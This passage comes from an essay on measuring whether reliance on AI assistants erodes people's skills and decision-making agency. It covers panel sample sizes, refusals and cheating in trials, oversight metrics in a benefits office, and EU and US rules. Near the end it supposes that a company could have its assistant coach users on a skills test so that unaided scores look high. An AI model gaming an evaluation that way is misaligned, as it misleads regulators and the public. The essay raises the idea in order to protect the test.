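The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers need about 392 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 and about 1,570 to detect 0.1, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. If scores on a 100-point test have a spread of 15 points, these effects are 3 points and 1.5 points. With a stricter false-alarm level of 0.5%, the 1.96 becomes 2.81, and detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 666 people per group.

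A standing panel can also pool results from several rounds. Four yearly rounds of 392 per group total 1,568 per group, nearly enough to detect an effect of 0.1 if the effect stays the same. But the effect may change, since members would be using different assistants by the fourth year.

The first test also reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can adjust for each person's starting ability. If first and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, the number falls by 49%, from 392 to about 200 per group.

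The gap between the halves can shrink even as both get worse. Suppose that in the first year members who carry on with AI score 55 and those who take a break score 58, and three years later the scores are 50 and 51. The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1, possibly because eight weeks without AI is no longer long enough to get the skill back, rather than because AI has become less harmful. Tracking new members' scores is meant to detect this problem.

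Taking part in the panel could discourage people from experimenting. A shopkeeper who knows that researchers will ask about her trials may choose safer ones. To check, researchers could avoid contacting a random tenth of the panel between the first and last tests, then ask everyone what they had tried since the first test. If the members who weren't contacted had tried more, the questions probably discouraged the others. Either way, researchers should count failed trials as trials and never share anyone's results with lenders or employers.

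### Refusals, dropout and cheating

Many people won't give up AI, even for pay. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found this when it studied how AI affects experienced programmers' speed. From August 2025 it paid 57 of them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More programmers declined to take part than in an earlier study because they didn't want to work without AI. Lower pay probably contributed, since the earlier study had offered $150 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR concluded that its results were an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds programmers up.

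The panel would have the same problem, and its results would leave out the people who matter most. Suppose eight weeks without AI would raise the scores of the most dependent 30% of members by 0.5 and everyone else's by 0.1. The true average gain is 0.22. If all the dependent members refuse to give up AI, the measured average would be 0.1, less than half the true figure.

The best remedy is to keep people who refuse the break in the group the lottery assigned them to, and to test them anyway. Many people who won't give up AI for eight weeks will take an hour-long test without it. The measured effect will still be too small, but researchers can allow for this because they will know how many people refused. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. For the panel, though, a shorter break would leave less time for a skill to recover.

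Dropout and cheating increase the number of people needed. If 30% of members leave before the last test, the panel must start with 560 people per group to finish with 392. If a quarter of those on a break secretly use AI, as in one of Shen and Tamkin's early attempts, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.15, and the panel needs 697 people per group at the end, or 996 at the start. Adjusting for members' first scores would reduce the starting number to about 500 per group. So a panel of 1,000 AI users could probably detect an effect of 0.2, but not one of 0.1. Members could agree to software that records when they open an assistant, but not what they write, so that researchers would know how much members cheated.

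Even a perfect panel of this kind can't show the difference between AI users and people who never used AI, which Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call the skilling effect in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. In the earlier example, the shopkeeper scores 58 alone after a year with an adviser but would have reached 62 without one, so the skilling effect is −4.

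To measure the change, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people have AI throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it on random dates. This design can separate the effect of first getting AI from the effect of growing used to it. Of the 274 randomized trials of decision aids that they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool.

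People who have never used AI are getting harder to find, so researchers may need another comparison group. An employer introducing an assistant could give it to teams in a random order, leaving some teams without it for a year. Researchers could also vary the price of help, as Wu and colleagues did in their puzzle experiment, where people used help more when it was cheap. Half of the panel could get unlimited AI, while the other half pay for each request from an allowance and keep what they don't spend. But if the price only halves people's use, it may also halve the effect, and the panel would then need four times as many members to detect it.

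### Is it any of the government's business?

Someone who is happy to let AI plan her trials may find it paternalistic for a statistics office to worry about her skills. The panel is voluntary and involves no restrictions, so the objection applies more to what a government might do with the results. It would be a strong objection to a rule requiring assistants to withhold answers from adults who ask for them.

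There is reason to measure this even if people choose well. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community whose members need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances. People who make an effort to learn also add to the shared knowledge. If AI gives them good advice, they make less effort, and the shared knowledge shrinks. According to the MIT Stone Center's research summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but the loss outweighs the gain when AI agents become very accurate.

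This model is theoretical, so it can't show how large the loss is or whether AI systems will add enough knowledge of their own to offset it. But it supports a familiar kind of argument for public statistics. If a shopkeeper's failed trial saves her neighbours from the same mistake, they have an interest in whether she keeps experimenting, and none of them can find that out alone.

### RAND's recommendations in a benefits office

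For decisions that people make together, Moon and Boudreaux of RAND make four recommendations:

- Agency evaluations: test whether an AI system leaves fewer people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which options people see.
- Human participation thresholds: consider a minimum human presence in decisions with high stakes, such as those in government, the military and critical infrastructure.
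- Long-run monitoring: track who belongs to the decisive coalitions over the years, since no single change may look serious.
- Reversibility tests: check whether the organisation could go back to human decisions.

In RAND's interview, Boudreaux also suggests tracking changes in how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI is allowed to make. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new model affects human decision-making.

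Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that reads every application for help with rent and recommends granting or refusing it, and an officer makes the decision. As long as she can overrule the system alone, she is a decisive coalition of one. If the office starts requiring a supervisor to approve every override, she needs the agreement of either the AI or the supervisor. The office may only want consistent decisions, but the change gives the AI a share of the power to decide. A participation threshold could prevent this by requiring that an officer can always grant a benefit on her own.

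A low override rate can mean that officers have stopped thinking or that the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and officers override 50. The override rate is 5% whether they caught 45 mistakes and overrode 5 good recommendations, or caught 5 mistakes and overrode 45 good recommendations. If managers set a target of 5%, officers can meet it by overriding recommendations at random. The office should instead have independent experts recheck a random sample of cases and report what share of the AI's mistakes the officers caught.

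Companies and regulators could track how long officers take to decide cases. If the typical time falls from 20 minutes to 6, the AI may just be doing the routine reading. It is more worrying if complicated cases also take 6 minutes, or if officers spend no more time on cases the AI got wrong than on others.

**Who sets the options.** The system might offer only "grant" and "refuse", although the law also allows an emergency payment while the office checks the facts. In one in twenty cases, chosen at random, officers could write down their own options before seeing the system's, like the traders with their summer trials. The office should do the same for its own experiments, such as attempts to reduce mistakes on application forms.

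**Exercises without AI.** Once a quarter, a team could spend a day deciding cases without AI, using copies of old cases so that no applicant has to wait. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes an informal version in a hospital, where researchers asked two staff members who plan radiation treatment to make a plan from scratch. The paper presents the exercise as a vivid example of lost skill, but it can't show how much skill anyone lost, because the two were tested only once and had no earlier score for comparison.

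Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain how to do this more rigorously. The organisation plants known mistakes in some cases, mixes them with sound ones, and counts both the mistakes that people catch and the sound cases they wrongly reject. Both counts go into an index called d′ (a different measure from the effect size d):

d′ = z(share of mistakes caught) − z(share of sound cases rejected),

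where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose officers catch 80% of the mistakes and reject 10% of the sound cases, which gives a d′ of 2.12. A year later they still catch 80% but reject 30% of the sound cases, and d′ is 1.37. Someone who looked only at the mistakes they caught would think that nothing had changed, while many more people would have been refused their rent.

Good results with the AI don't show that an office could manage without it. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a mediocre checking tool caught 86.8% of errors with the tool and 75.0% when the tool first failed. With an excellent tool, it caught 99.3% of errors, but only 21.5% when the tool first failed. The better the tool was, the less it was worth paying people to stay in practice. These figures come from assumptions rather than real offices, but the incentive seems realistic.

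The exercises would also help the office estimate how long it would take to restore human decision-making. If training begins only when the AI fails, new officers won't be ready for the first few months. Suppose the office needs 20 officers who can decide cases alone, new ones take four months to train, and a tenth of those available leave or fall ill each month. If it starts with 20, it has fewer than 15 by the fourth monthly round of decisions. To have 20 in that round, it must start with 28 or already have trainees on the way.

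Other industries already require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. All operators also take a yearly test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A benefits office could likewise require each officer to decide a certain number of cases a month without AI. This would be more useful than requiring a human signature on every decision, because an officer can sign 400 decisions a day without reading them.

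Someone has to track how often people work without automation. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to tell how often they did.

All this costs money. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring people to always be able to catch half of the errors on their own added nothing to costs with the two weaker tools and about 15% with the best one. A benefits office that thousands of people rely on for their rent can justify that expense, but a hardware shop with two employees can't and shouldn't have to. The publicly funded panel would cover the shop's owner, and tax records already cover the business.

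### What law and practice already provide

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring some of this. Under *Article 14* of the Act, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Systems that decide who qualifies for essential public benefits generally count as high-risk. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

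These rules don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended several deadlines. For systems that affect access to essential services, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027, more than a year later than planned, according to another law firm's article, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then, as Gan and Gan point out, the Act won't specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could cope without it.

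Companies that make the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the Act. The relevant part, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This definition doesn't cover people who can shut down a model but can no longer do the work themselves.

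Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to "society as a whole", and consider whether the damage would be hard to reverse. A gradual loss of the ability to experiment might qualify. However, the code covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and a shopkeeper can lose her skills by relying on an ordinary one. Signatories must still take into account relevant information from the EU's AI Office. If a panel found a decline, the AI Office could send the results to signatories, who would then have to consider whether their models contributed. A company could also fund a panel as part of its work under the code, whose examples of post-release monitoring include user feedback, privacy-protecting analysis of logs, and support for academic studies of a model's effects.

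In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It covers staff proficiency, training and oversight, but doesn't set how much skill staff should have without AI. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that NIST could also measure the make-up of decisive coalitions. National statistics offices, including the US Census Bureau, already ask businesses whether they use AI. They could also ask what those businesses tried last year and who thought of it, though the answers couldn't replace testing people directly.

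The AI Act, the code and NIST's framework don't require anyone to find out whether AI users are becoming more or less able to set their own goals, run their own trials or manage without the assistant. AI companies publish findings about their users voluntarily, as Anthropic does in its studies of Claude conversations, and they could stop if the results became embarrassing.

A company that evaluates its own work also chooses the questions. Outside evaluators can help reduce that control, and they gained more access in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish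 independently. OpenAI may still remove confidential information and ask for delays. The EU code also commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators free access to their models.

An evaluator inside a company could check how it samples and classifies conversations, and whether it leaves out bad results. But access to the model wouldn't let her test the people who use it, so she would still need outside test scores to learn what they can do alone. If regulators rewarded companies for high unaided scores, a company that knew the test could have its assistant coach people in greenhouse puzzles. The university that runs the panel should therefore keep the questions secret and replace all but a few every year, keeping those few so that scores remain comparable. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience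 running such trials, lists standardized task libraries among the emerging solutions. A shared library would save each country from writing its own test, as long as the AI companies couldn't read it.
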